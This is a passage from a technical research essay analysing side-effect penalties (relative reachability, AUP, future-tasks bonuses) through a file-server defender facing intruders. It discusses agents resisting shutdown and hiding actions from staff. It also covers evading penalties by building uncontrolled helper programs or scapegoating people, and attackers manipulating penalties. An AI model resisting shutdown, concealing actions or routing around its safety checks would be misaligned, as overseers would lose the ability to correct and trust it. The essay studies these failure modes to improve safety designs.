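In a discussion of baseline choices, Turner rejected the present-state baseline, arguing that it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on and could stay on, so letting somebody switch it off would bring a heavy penalty. The 2018 post raises a similar worry about relative reachability, since an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start.

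The experiments gave different results on whether an agent with the starting-state baseline disables the switch. With every starting-state penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the agent left the switch alone, which they think is probably because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' test, an AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1.

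The choice of penalty weight may explain much of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.67 for this comparison, while Krakovna and colleagues picked whichever weight gave the best behavior. Both results could be correct if the starting-state penalty restrains the agent only at high weights.

Whether the defender does better by resisting shutdown could also depend on whether the penalty continues afterward. Suppose the server example runs for ten steps with a weight of 8, and the defender can stay on only by permanently removing the other actor, much as the agent in the grid world had to disable its switch. Removal then adds a penalty of 4 per step, or 40 in total. Being switched off adds a penalty of 8 at the first step. If the episode ends there, the total stays at 8 and the defender does better by accepting shutdown. But if the penalty keeps accumulating while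 the defender is off, the total reaches 80, so resisting is better.

So a starting-state agent might accept shutdown only because nobody counts its losses afterward, which wouldn't be a reliable safeguard. If the defender could also hold, its penalty for fending off each attempt to switch it off would be 0, and it would fend them off under either way of counting. It would also treat operators and intruders alike, so the starting-state baseline changes which side of the dilemma the defender faces but doesn't resolve it.

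### Checking who is at the switch

Operators could give the defender the missing information by signing their shutdown commands with a cryptographic key. The baseline could then let a shutdown go through only if it carried a valid signature. If an intruder without the key tried to shut the defender down, the defender would stay on in the baseline, though idle.

On the server, this baseline state is (W,L), with a wiped file, a live intruder and a running defender. The absolute penalty for holding falls from 1 to 0.5, the same as when only the file was in danger. For a signed shutdown, the baseline defender is off, and the penalty for holding is still 1. So authentication removes the part of the penalty for the defender's own survival. It doesn't remove the part for saving the file, and the absolute penalty for removing the intruder stays at 0.5.

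It also works only with an absolute penalty. A decrease-only penalty gives the defender no reason to obey a signed command, because staying on still counts as a gain. The penalty now also depends on a judgment about who has authority over the agent, though that judgment requires much less than a full account of what people value.

A bigger difficulty is that a signature only identifies a key, which an intruder may have stolen. The defender would then incur the full penalty for resisting the intruder. A defender that resists unsigned shutdowns may also resist a legitimate operator who has no time to sign anything in an emergency and simply cuts the power. But if it accepts unsigned shutdowns whenever it can't check for a signature, an intruder only has to block the check before shutting it down.

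Nayebi's recent extension of AUP includes a term in the agent's objective that penalizes any change in whether the off switch works. This term outranks both the general low-impact term and the task. It separates breaking the switch from keeping someone away from it, which the original AUP combined. If a defender kept an intruder away from the switch without breaking it, the term would be 0.

The low-impact term can be harsher. One of the auxiliary scores that Nayebi suggests for it is the highest probability, across all possible behaviours of the environment, that something switches the agent off within $k$ steps. Nayebi sets $k$ to 1 for maximum strictness. If an intruder is at the switch and the staff are two steps away, blocking the intruder lowers this score from 1 to 0. The defender is penalized, and the value of the file can't outweigh the penalty because the low-impact term outranks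 the task. If a member of staff is also at the switch, the score stays at 1 and there is no penalty. The score counts any outside process that could press the switch, so the defender can block an intruder without penalty only if somebody else could press it in time.

An intruder might also change the defender's own code, including whatever checks the signatures. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, once hacked, will ever violate corrigibility. The question is decidable over a limited number of steps, and efficient randomized checks exist for that case. Operators could therefore check whether a defender will stay corrigible for a fixed period, but could not certify that it always will.

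Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, also distinguishes between legitimate and illegitimate overseers. It asks the model not to undermine legitimate oversight through lying or sabotage, but says that this doesn't require obeying whoever has gained control of the model's weights. A side-effect penalty allows an agent to refuse an intruder's instructions, because the agent can refuse by doing nothing. But preventing the intruder from switching it off requires an action, to which the penalty applies.

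One reply to the bucket example was that people should run the agent in a secure server room and look after it there. This helps a defender less, because it has to work in places that intruders can reach. Still, its operators could run it on a separate machine with an off switch that only they can reach. The defender could then accept every shutdown without checking who ordered it, and the operators would be responsible for keeping intruders away from the switch.

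## Effects that depend on the attacker's choices

The attacker in the file server example has so far followed a fixed rule, but real intruders watch what defenders do. An intruder who loses one route into a network may try another, leave, or retaliate.

A Markov decision process can still represent an attacker who responds to the defender, as long as the state records what the attacker has seen, and the penalty formulas still give a number. But replacing the defender's action with a no-op now changes both the action's direct result and the attacker's response, and the number doesn't show how much of the deviation came from the attacker's choice. Turner tried to separate the two effects in 2018, before introducing AUP.

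### Who started the fire

Turner imagines a small forest fire in California and lists five ways an agent could cause it. The agent could light the fire itself, deliberately persuade someone else to light it, or incite someone unintentionally but perhaps predictably. It could also set off a chain of events that convinces someone to light the fire, or create a tiny disturbance that leads to a fire through the butterfly effect.

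Most people would blame the agent less with each case, yet in all five there is a fire only if the agent acts. Turner suspects that the later cases feel different because people can't foresee the results of their actions. An agent that could predict everything would not have this excuse. A defender that provokes an intruder into retaliating is usually near the middle of the list, because it doesn't intend the damage but could have foreseen it.

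Turner models this as a game in which a machine and the people around it each choose an action at every step. He assumes the machine can identify all the other agents and predict them perfectly, which is a strong assumption when the other agent is an intruder. Here, the attacker replaces the people and the defender replaces the machine. Let $\text{effects}(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be everything that happens, now or later, when the attacker follows policy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows $\pi_D$.

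The simple counterfactual penalizes the defender for every effect that would not have happened if it had done nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_A, \pi_D) \setminus \text{effects}(\pi_A, \varnothing).$$

This applies the inaction baseline to a list of effects. The attacker can behave differently when the defender acts than when it does nothing, so the defender is also penalized for whatever its actions led the attacker to do.

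Turner wanted the penalty to leave out other agents' free choices. He shows that it still counts them if the baseline is a rerun in which the machine is idle but everyone else behaves as if it had acted. In his example, a person can reach a vase only after the machine has pushed it to the left. The machine pushes the vase, and the person decides to break it. In the rerun, the person makes the same decision, but the vase stays whole because nobody has pushed it. The machine is therefore still penalized for the person's choice.

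The iterative counterfactual fixes this by going through the plan one step at a time. Let $\pi_D^{:t}$ mean that the defender follows its plan for $t$ steps and then stops. For each step, the method compares stopping just after it with stopping just before it, while the attacker behaves the same way in both runs. One way to write the effects of step $t$ is

$$\text{effects}\bigl(\pi_A|\pi_D^{:t-1},\ \pi_D^{:t}\bigr) \setminus \text{effects}\bigl(\pi_A|\pi_D^{:t-1},\ \pi_D^{:t-1}\bigr),$$

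where $\pi_A|\pi_D^{:t-1}$ is what the attacker does if it has seen only the first $t-1$ steps. In the vase example, the first comparison charges the machine for moving the vase, since the person hasn't yet reacted. In the second, the machine has pushed the vase in both runs and the person breaks it in both, so the broken vase cancels out.

The method then drops any effect that doesn't occur under the full plan. Otherwise, an agent that knocked a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for breaking it, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had stopped halfway. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of other agents.

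### Clinginess or scapegoating

Turner found that each counterfactual creates its own bad incentive. Under the simple counterfactual, other people's reactions count against the agent, so it has a reason to prevent them. This problem is called clinginess, and Turner thinks it is even worse with no counterfactual at all, as with the starting-state baseline that led agents to take the sushi from the diner. Under the iterative counterfactual, other people's actions don't count against the agent, so it can avoid a penalty by getting somebody else to cause the effect. This is called scapegoating, and the agent could do it by threatening people or coercing them more directly.

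In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, Turner recalls this tradeoff as strong evidence against any simple idea at the core of "impact". A person might break a vase because the agent is holding a gun to their head, or for their own reasons after the agent has done something harmless. Turner saw no way to tell these cases apart without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

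### The hostage database

Suppose the server holds a database as well as the file. An attacker is about to wipe the file and says it will destroy the database if the defender blocks the wipe. The defender can permanently block access to the file but can't protect the database in time. Neither the file nor the database has a backup, and the defender could destroy either one itself. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave the attacker out of the state, which gives four states: both intact, only the file intact, only the database intact, and neither intact.

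If the defender does nothing, it loses the file and keeps the database. If it blocks the attacker and the attacker carries out the threat, it keeps the file and loses the database. Applying the two counterfactuals to undiscounted relative reachability gives these penalties for blocking:

| Counterfactual and treatment of gains | Attacker backs down | Attacker destroys the database |
|---|---|---|
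| Simple, decrease-only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Simple, absolute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Iterative, decrease-only | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative, absolute | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the simple counterfactual with a decrease-only penalty, the threat works. The defender incurs a penalty of 0.25 for losing the option of an intact database with no file. With a weight of 8, this reduces its reward by 2 units per step. Any reward for keeping the file intact would make the defender block the attacker if there were no threat, but the threat raises the threshold to 2 per step. If the defender thinks there is only an even chance that the attacker will carry out the threat, the threshold is 1.

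The absolute penalty is 0.5 whether or not the attacker follows through. It already counts the rescue of the file as a deviation, and losing the database replaces part of that gain with a loss of the same size. The equal penalties are a quirk of counting states. An AUP penalty could instead use three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the defender can achieve it: reading the file, searching the database and updating the database. The penalty for blocking would then be 1/3 if the attacker backs down and 1 if it follows through. How much a threat raises the penalty therefore depends on how many of the auxiliary goals need the threatened asset.

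An attacker can also raise the penalty by promising to do no harm. Suppose the intruder offers to leave both the file and the database alone as long as nobody interferes. Both are then intact in the baseline, and the decrease-only penalty for provoking the intruder into destroying the database doubles to 0.5. If the intruder would have destroyed everything anyway, the same penalty would be 0. The penalty is therefore largest when the defender acts against an intruder who credibly promises to do nothing, even though that promise only covers what happens if the defender does not act.

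Giving in can be the right choice, because the database may be worth far more than the file. A careful human defender would also take the threat into account. But the penalty doesn't measure what either is worth, and an attacker who expects the defender to give in loses nothing by making the threat.

The iterative counterfactual doesn't penalize the defender for the loss of the database. In the first comparison, the attacker hasn't yet seen the block, so the database survives in both runs. In the second, the block is in place in both runs, so the attacker destroys the database in both. The defender therefore has no reason to protect the database and would trigger its destruction to save a trivial file.

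The exemption also covers deliberate provocation. Suppose the database slows down the defender's work. If the defender deletes it while the file is intact, the decrease-only penalty is 0.5. If the defender goads the attacker into destroying it, the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 if the defender frightens an administrator into deleting it, because the iterative counterfactual treats administrators and attackers alike.

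Turner suspected that a better method might involve the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the average difference they make by joining, taken over every order in which the group could form. In the hostage case, the database is destroyed only if the defender blocks the attacker and the attacker retaliates. Neither action makes a difference without the other, so each party gets half the responsibility, and the defender's penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But a defender that forced an administrator to delete the database would also get only half the responsibility, so the Shapley value reduces both problems without distinguishing extortion from retaliation.

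### Turner's claim for AUP

*Towards a New Impact Measure* claims that AUP avoids the tradeoff altogether. The post argues that thinking about effects on the world was a mistake because it forces a designer to decide who caused them. AUP measures only how an action changes what the agent can achieve, so nobody has to assign responsibility.

The argument about scapegoating is that an agent doesn't reduce its penalty by acting through someone else, because AUP's inaction rollout includes other people's reactions. If the agent gets an administrator to delete a database, its ability to pursue goals that need the database falls as much as if the agent had deleted it directly.

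The argument about clinginess depends on the stepwise baseline. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions are part of what happens by default, so the agent would be penalized again for stopping them. It therefore has no reason to interfere with people who are already responding to it.

Both arguments depend on the rollouts. In the hostage case, a stepwise penalty computed only one step ahead behaves like the iterative counterfactual. The database is still intact at the first step, and its destruction is the default by the second, so the decrease-only penalty for the loss is 0. If the penalty averages over a rollout with $\gamma = 0.9$, the forecast after the block includes the attacker's revenge from the next step onward, so blocking incurs a penalty of $0.9/4 = 0.225$. That is close to the 0.25 under the simple counterfactual, though the defender incurs it only once.

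The rollouts that stop a defender from using scapegoats also make it sensitive to threats. If an agent is penalized for reactions it deliberately provokes, it is also penalized for reactions that an attacker has chosen in order to deter it. AUP can't treat the two differently because its penalty doesn't depend on who is responsible.

### Restraining people before they can react

The argument about clinginess covers only what the agent does after people have begun to react. Before it acts, their predicted reactions still add to its penalty, and it can lower the penalty by preventing those reactions. Suppose a defender plans to disconnect a compromised payroll server, and its model predicts that the staff will respond by rebuilding half the network. The defender could lock the staff out of their accounts first, or hide the disconnection from them. Either step has its own penalty, but the total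 penalty falls if that is smaller than the penalty for the rebuilding.

Turner's post lists clinginess and concealment (attempts to reduce the impact of people's reactions to a plan) among the strange tactics that could exploit AUP. Turner also expects AUP agents to avoid doing anything that would make people more likely to shut them down. That should discourage an open lockout, but Turner writes that such an agent might still do small, bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would find out.

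The same incentive that can make the defender lock out its own staff can also produce good security practice. In the hostage case, the defender could cut the attacker's connection to the database before blocking the attacker from the file, if it has time. Cutting a connection that it can restore carries no undiscounted decrease-only penalty, and it avoids the 0.225 penalty for the retaliation. Human defenders isolate valuable systems before confronting an intruder for much the same reason. Under the iterative counterfactual, the defender wouldn't take this precaution, because the retaliation carries no penalty.

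Turner proposes a remedy called intent verification, which gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't make the agent's task more achievable than doing nothing would. This is meant to block actions whose only purpose is to lower the penalty, since an agent simply pursuing its task would have no use for them. Locking out the staff doesn't help disconnect the payroll server, so it would fail the check.

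But cutting the connection to the database would also fail the check if the defender's only task is to save the file. The check would allow it if the task also included keeping the database safe, so the operators would have to think in advance of everything an attacker might threaten. The post concedes that the check may be too strict. It can also be too loose when a single action bundles many smaller ones. "Contain the intruder" might pass even if it included a lockout, so Turner suggests following the plan that would be best for the task alone and stopping when its impact becomes too large.

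### Handing the defense to a helper

Instead of manipulating people, a defender could build another program to do its work. Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the penalized agent itself can do, and Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical. If the helper program gains great abilities, the defender's penalty doesn't count them unless the defender can use them.

Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures*, worked out which penalties a helper can evade. Under the inaction baseline, the answer depends on the treatment of gains. For each goal $g$, let the excess be $V_g(s) - V_g(s')$, the amount by which an agent's ability in the actual state exceeds its ability in the baseline. If a defender and its helper work together, they can do at least as well as the defender can alone:

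$$\text{excess}_g(\text{defender and helper}) \;\ge\; \text{excess}_g(\text{defender}).$$

A decrease-only penalty shrinks as the excess rises, so the pair's penalty can never be larger than the defender's, and limiting the defender's losses also limits the pair's. A penalty on gains grows with the excess, so a small penalty for the defender is weak evidence of how powerful the pair has become. An absolute penalty counts both losses and gains, so it controls losses but largely fails to control gains.

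Armstrong describes how an agent could evade a penalty on changes in its measured abilities. The agent builds a helper that disables it so that it can only do nothing or ask the helper to pursue one of the auxiliary goals. The helper grants these requests just far enough to keep the agent's measured abilities at their baseline level. The agent then does nothing and incurs almost no penalty, while the helper gains power without restriction and carries out the task.

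On the file server, an absolute penalty with the inaction baseline gives the defender a penalty of 0.5 per step for holding the attacker off. A helper could hold the attacker off instead, wiping the file if the defender asks and removing the attacker only after the file is gone. The defender could then still reach both states it could reach in the baseline, but not a clean server with an intact file, so its penalty falls to 0.25 per step. The remaining 0.25 is for the file being intact, and the helper can't remove this part if the measure includes a goal for that state. Armstrong likewise finds that the penalty still limits how well the pair actually achieves the auxiliary goals, though not how well it could achieve them.

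The stepwise baseline is easier to evade. Once the helper is running, the baseline of doing nothing includes the helper's work, so the actual state matches the baseline at every step, whatever the helper does. If the penalty looks only one step ahead and the helper starts work at once, the defender is penalized 0.25 for building it and nothing afterward. If the defender held off the attacker without a helper, its total discounted penalty would be 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. This is why Armstrong thinks a helper can get around any measure with this baseline. A measure based on facts about the world prevents this only if its baseline is a world in which the agent never acted and so never built the helper.

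*Towards a New Impact Measure* claimed that creating a powerful successor would have about as much impact as being one. This holds if the successor takes orders, because the agent can then use its abilities, but Armstrong's helper refuses most orders. Naiff and Goel likewise stress that the helper must be outside the agent's control by the time it begins to act, since otherwise its actions count as the agent's own. They also point out that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building anything, which brings back the scapegoating incentive that the penalty was supposed to avoid.

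A helper would let a defender save files that an absolute penalty discourages it from saving, but the helper would also evade the part of the penalty that makes an AUP agent accept shutdown. The defender could let its operators switch it off while the helper went on blocking them from the server. Turner's post similarly notes that whatever an AUP agent has set running may keep running after the agent stops. Nayebi addresses the problem through corrigibility rather than by counting the helper's abilities, and proves a guarantee that extends to agents that spawn other agents, even when the agent has learned its objectives with small errors.

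## When doing nothing leads to disaster

If an agent driving a car along a winding road does nothing, the car goes straight and crashes at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to show a weakness in the stepwise inaction baseline, which lets the agent spill coffee in the car without penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

For example, suppose there are three states: on the road with a full cup, on the road with a spilled cup, and crashed with a spilled cup. The agent can only move down this list. The baseline is the crash, from which the agent can reach only one state. Under decrease-only relative reachability, steering around the bend carries no penalty with or without a spill, because either way the agent can reach more states than it could after the crash. Under the absolute version, the penalty for steering is 2/3 with a full cup and 1/3 with a spilled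 one. Spilling the coffee halves the penalty because it brings the number of reachable states closer to the baseline's.

The full inaction baseline depends on when the agent took over. A parked car stays parked if nobody drives it, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take the wheel from a human on the highway, in which case this baseline includes the crash too. They consider designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna had already listed as an open question whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad.

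A defender that starts work during an attack is like the agent that takes over a moving car, because doing nothing leads to disaster in both cases. On the file server, the defender could wipe the file itself without penalty because doing nothing would lead to the same state. A different deviation measure wouldn't help, because any sensible measure gives a deviation of 0 between identical states. Rollouts wouldn't help either, since identical states have identical forecasts, and the penalty would stay at 0 even with a larger weight.

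The recent paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the same reference point. Its threshold is the expected value of the world with no agent deployed, and an agent's performance is detrimental only if it falls below that. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has fallen from the threshold toward a second value, roughly that of a world nobody has arranged to suit people. According to the paper, this second value should be far lower. But if an attacker is almost certain to wreck an undefended world, the threshold may also be very low, and the performance of an agent that wrecked the world itself might not fall below it.

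### A bonus for future tasks

The future-tasks method gives an agent a bonus for preserving its ability to do future tasks, as in the later version of the sushi experiment. Krakovna and colleagues proposed it in 2020, reasoning that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

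The version with a baseline uses the imagined world of the inaction baseline, in which the agent follows a baseline policy such as doing nothing. To estimate the bonus at a given step, the algorithm:

1. draws a future task at random;
2. simulates two agents pursuing its goal by the best available route, one starting from the real state and the other, called the reference agent, from the imagined state;
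3. gives credit only if both reach the goal, with less credit the longer the slower one takes.

In a world without chance, the bonus comes to

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D(s_t)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \min\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s_t;x),\ \mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;x)\bigr).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on future tasks, and $D(s_t)$ is 1 if the episode ends in state $s_t$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. The minimum filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

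Krakovna and colleagues note that this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Since $\min(a,b) = b - \max(b-a,\,0)$, the formula splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta\, D(s_t)\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x} \mathrm{Reach}(s'_t;x) \;-\; d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t)\right].$$

The first part measures how much the reference agent could still do in the imagined world, which the real agent can't change. The second part is the decrease-only penalty with the inaction baseline. So that penalty shares any problem the future-tasks bonus has in a ruined baseline world.

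### Schimpf and Fluri's argument

Schimpf and Fluri, two participants in a research program called the AI Safety Camp, argue that a hostile agent could neutralize the method completely. They present this as a hypothesis, in an appendix to a post on the Alignment Forum. In their scenario, an AI has an unsafe task reward and relies on the future-tasks bonus to keep it in check. No other powerful AI exists yet, but someone will soon build a hostile one unless the first AI prevents it, and the hostile AI will remake the Earth for its own purposes. The baseline policy is to do nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

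1. Whatever the real AI does, the algorithm keeps simulating the world in which it did nothing.
2. In that simulated world, the hostile AI eventually appears, even if the real AI has prevented it in the real world.
3. The hostile AI destroys the simulated Earth, so the reference agent can no longer reach any reasonable state.
4. The bonus requires both agents to reach the goal. The reference agent never does, so the bonus falls to zero.
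5. From then on, only the unsafe task reward is left.

The algorithm in the 2020 paper largely supports this. It uses the baseline policy to advance the imagined world at every step, never resets that world to match the real one, and gives credit only when both agents are in the goal state. The minimum in the formula can never exceed what the reference agent can achieve.

But the bonus doesn't fall exactly to zero. The method draws its goals from all states, including ruined ones, and the reference agent can always "reach" the state it is already in. On the file server, the imagined world is in (W,L) after one step, with a wiped file and a live attacker. With almost no discounting, and before multiplying by $\beta D$, the bonus is:

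| First action | Resulting state | Tasks that earn credit | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (W,L) | (W,L), (W,R) | 0.5 |
| Hold | (I,L) | (W,L), (W,R) | 0.5 |
| Remove the attacker | (I,R) | (W,R) | 0.25 |
| Wipe the file | (W,L) | (W,L), (W,R) | 0.5 |

Before the attack, all four tasks earned credit. Now only the tasks that end with a wiped file do, so the remaining bonus rewards the defender for staying able to bring about that outcome. The defender gets the same bonus whether it saves the file or wipes it, and loses half the bonus if it removes the attacker.

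When more files are at stake, the bonus is closer to the zero given by Schimpf and Fluri. Suppose the server has ten files, the state doesn't include the attacker, and the attacker would have wiped all ten. The reference agent can then reach only 1 of 1,024 states, the one with no files. The real defender can always reach that state by wiping whatever is left, so its bonus is 1/1,024 whether it saves every file or destroys them all. Raising $\beta$ wouldn't change this, because every plan gets the same bonus. So the conclusion that the method no longer restrains the agent still holds, even though the bonus isn't quite zero.

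### When the collapse takes effect

The bonus collapses only once it is too late to save the imagined world. The imagined agent does nothing while the real one works, but the reference agent then pursues each future task as well as it can. If the reference agent could still stop the attack while pursuing a task and then complete it, the task counts as achievable.

An agent that plans ahead will nevertheless take the collapse into account earlier. If the imagined world loses all its value at step $k$ and the real agent is still working then, the most it can collect in total is

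$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\beta = \beta\,(1-\gamma^k).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the paper's exact experiments, a collapse at step 10 leaves less than 10% of the bonus to restrain the agent, even at the start of the episode. An agent that finishes its task before the collapse could still get the whole bonus, because $D$ is 1 when the episode ends. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for finishing before the attack would have succeeded, but not for stopping the attack.

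The collapse is less severe when the attack might fail. If the attack would succeed only 30% of the time, the tasks it would ruin keep about 70% of their value on average.

How researchers estimate the baseline also affects whether the defender wipes the file. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues based the estimate on the outcomes the agent had seen when it did nothing. Where it had never tried doing nothing, they assumed that the state would stay the same. A defender that had never been idle during an attack would therefore have an intact file in its baseline, and the bonus would discourage it from wiping the file. This protection would end the first time an attack succeeded while the defender was idle, because the defender would then have seen what happens when it does nothing.

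### Dividing by what is left

AUP has the opposite problem when designers divide its penalty by what the agent could attain after doing nothing, as Turner and colleagues usually do. This divisor is stable when there is no attack but shrinks during one.

Suppose the defender's attainable utility is 1 if it defends the server and $u$ if it does nothing. The scaled penalty for defending is

$$\frac{|1-u|}{u} = \frac{1}{u} - 1.$$

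For comparison, an action that destroyed all of the defender's remaining abilities would have a scaled penalty of $|0-u|/u = 1$.

| Attainable utility after doing nothing | Defending, not scaled | Defending, scaled | Destroying everything, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |

The penalty for defending has no upper limit, while the penalty for total destruction never exceeds 1. If the defender would lose more than half its abilities by doing nothing, saving the server carries a larger penalty than destroying it. With Turner and colleagues' weight of 0.67, defending would reduce the reward by about 6 in the second row and 66 in the third, compared with a task reward of 1.

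The random goals that Turner and colleagues used would rarely produce figures this large. They gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal, so being stuck in a single ruined state is still worth about half the maximum on average. The scaled penalty for a rescue would then be at most about 1. The penalty grows much larger if the goals depend on the things under attack. For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues suggest a small set of goals related to the agent's work, and a defender's goals might well include reading and updating its files. The penalty also grows if the attacker is about to disable the defender, since a disabled agent can't pursue any goal. In that case $u$ approaches 0, where the formula is undefined.

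Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action. This works only if designers measure the mild action's penalty beforehand. Suppose the mild action changes 1% of whatever ability the defender would otherwise have. If designers measure its penalty on a quiet day, they get 0.01, and the scaled penalty for defending can never exceed 100. If they measure it during an attack that would leave an ability of 0.01, they get 0.0001, and the scaled penalty for defending is 9,900.

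A later version of AUP avoids the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) averages the changes over the auxiliary goals without dividing by the ability left after doing nothing, so the penalty for defending is 0.9 or 0.99 instead of 9 or 99. But designers then have to adjust the penalty's weight to suit the size of the auxiliary rewards.

### Which penalties escape

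One failure is that the defender can destroy, without penalty, whatever the attacker would have destroyed. A separate failure is that the penalty for saving it grows without limit.

| Penalty | Destroying what the attacker would have destroyed | Saving it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline, snapshot from before the attack | Penalized | Not penalized |
| Either inaction baseline, decrease-only; future tasks | Not penalized | Not penalized, unless the defender gives up some other option |
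| Either inaction baseline, absolute, not scaled | Not penalized | Penalized, up to a fixed limit |
| AUP scaled by ability after doing nothing | Not penalized | Penalized without limit |

Only the starting-state baseline avoids both, but it brings back the clinginess and outdated snapshots that led researchers to abandon it. With this baseline, even scaling would favor defending. If attainable utility was 1 at the start and would be 0.1 after doing nothing, doing nothing would receive a scaled penalty of 9 and defending would receive none.

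Among the inaction baselines, the stepwise one is distorted by the attack only until the defender removes the attacker. The future-tasks bonus remains distorted even then, because the hypothetical world it uses for comparison still contains the attack.

### Causing the failures on purpose

The hostile AI in Schimpf and Fluri's scenario doesn't need to know anything about side-effect penalties. An attacker who does know about them could aim for either failure, and might not have to attack as long as the defender's model predicted that doing nothing would lead to ruin.

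In the example of the server with ten files, suppose AUP has one goal for each of the 1,024 states and divides the penalty by the defender's ability after doing nothing. If the attacker wipes one file per step, doing nothing halves the defender's ability each time, so the scaled penalty for blocking one step is 1. If the attacker instead prepares a script that will wipe all ten files at once, doing nothing would leave only 1 of the 1,024 states reachable, so the scaled penalty for blocking that step is 1,023. Preparing the script therefore raises the penalty for a single block about a thousandfold.

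The same script removes the penalty on the defender for deleting the files. An attacker could then leave the deletion to the defender if the defender's task reward favored it. For example, the penalty would give a defender rewarded for freeing disk space no reason to spare any file that the script was about to wipe.

How long the threat has to last depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the attacker must maintain it at every step. Under the future-tasks method or the inaction baseline, a single moment when an idle defender would have lost everything is enough for the rest of the run, even if the defender removes the attacker immediately afterward.

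The attacker's main difficulty is getting the defender's model to assign a high probability to the script running. If the model gives the script a 30% chance of running, the defender's expected ability after doing nothing is about 0.7, and the scaled penalty for blocking the script is only about 0.4. Schimpf and Fluri also argue that the future-tasks bonus can't be computed properly in practice, because errors build up as the method simulates its imagined world from the beginning. If the defender learns its baseline from experience, an attacker might still get around this by striking only when the defender is idle, which could teach it that doing nothing always leads to disaster.

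### What researchers have tested

Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, and the published tests of these penalties don't include an outside attacker. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, apart from the agent, only a conveyor belt and a hungry diner change the world. The largest test of AUP, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used SafeLife, a set of grid worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Turner and colleagues state that their method neither assumes nor models another agent.

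One of their four tasks includes objects that produce new cells at random, a steady source of outside change. The AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. An agent with a simple penalty for differing from the starting state usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. But these objects don't respond to the agent or try to defeat it. The researchers also scored side effects by comparing the final pattern with how it would have evolved naturally, so an agent that rescued a doomed pattern would have received a worse score.

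*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced these worlds, proposes competitive play between several agents as a future use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested an AUP-like penalty with an adversary, but the adversary was the penalized agent itself, and the method relies on having a safe baseline action to fall back on.

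## Whether task rewards and human approval can make room for defence

A penalty that discourages defense might do no harm if something else outweighed it. Operators could pay the defender enough to act anyway, or approve its costly acts one at a time. Schimpf and Fluri argue that payment can't solve the problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Protecting people from a hostile AI may take drastic acts. Their simplified example is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival.
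2. Current penalties can't tell good drastic acts from bad ones, so they block both unless the designers make an exception, for example by rewarding a particular act.
3. Nobody can list in advance every drastic act that might be needed.
4. The penalties would therefore block some of the defense that people need.

With some baselines and deviation measures, they argue, relative reachability could allow useful interference, but would then also allow harmful interference, such as stopping people from switching the agent off. They say AUP, which Turner and colleagues designed to avoid interference, would prevent it "at all costs". In their view, the future-tasks method doesn't distinguish good interference from bad either, and a hostile agent can neutralize it as well.

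The file server example supports the conclusion about relative reachability. There, a penalty that counts only decreases relative to the inaction baseline lets the defender hold off an intruder and an administrator equally freely. But the conclusion about AUP is too strong, because AUP's penalty is usually finite, so a large enough reward outweighs it.

### What defense has to earn

Suppose again that the defender on the file server earns $r$ for each step that ends with the file intact. Under an absolute penalty with the inaction baseline, the defender protects the file only if $r$ exceeds the penalty for holding, which is $0.5\beta$ per step. The same comparison gives a break-even reward for each of the other penalties. The figures below assume that holds always work and that the snapshot shows an intact file and a live attacker. The stepwise figures use $\gamma = 0.9$ and no rollouts.

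| Penalty | Reward per step needed to hold | Reward per step needed to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction, absolute | $0.5\beta$ | $0.5\beta$ |
| Inaction, decrease-only | 0 | $0.25\beta$ |
| Stepwise, absolute | $0.5\beta$ | $0.05\beta$ |
| Stepwise, decrease-only | 0 | $0.025\beta$ |
| Starting-state | $-0.5\beta$ | 0 |

Where the table shows 0, any positive reward is enough. With the starting-state baseline, the defender would keep the file even if doing so reduced its reward. Only some current penalties therefore block defence unless the reward outweighs them. Absolute penalties do so with either inaction baseline, and decrease-only penalties do so more weakly, for permanent removal.

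Where defense does have a price, operators can lower the weight $\beta$ or raise the reward $r$. Lowering the weight makes unwanted side effects cheaper too. Suppose the defender could also gain $g$ per step from some careless shortcut that causes a separate deviation of $d$. It takes the shortcut whenever $g$ is more than $\beta d$. A weight that permits the defense and prevents the shortcut has to satisfy

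$$\frac{g}{d} < \beta < \frac{r}{0.5}.$$

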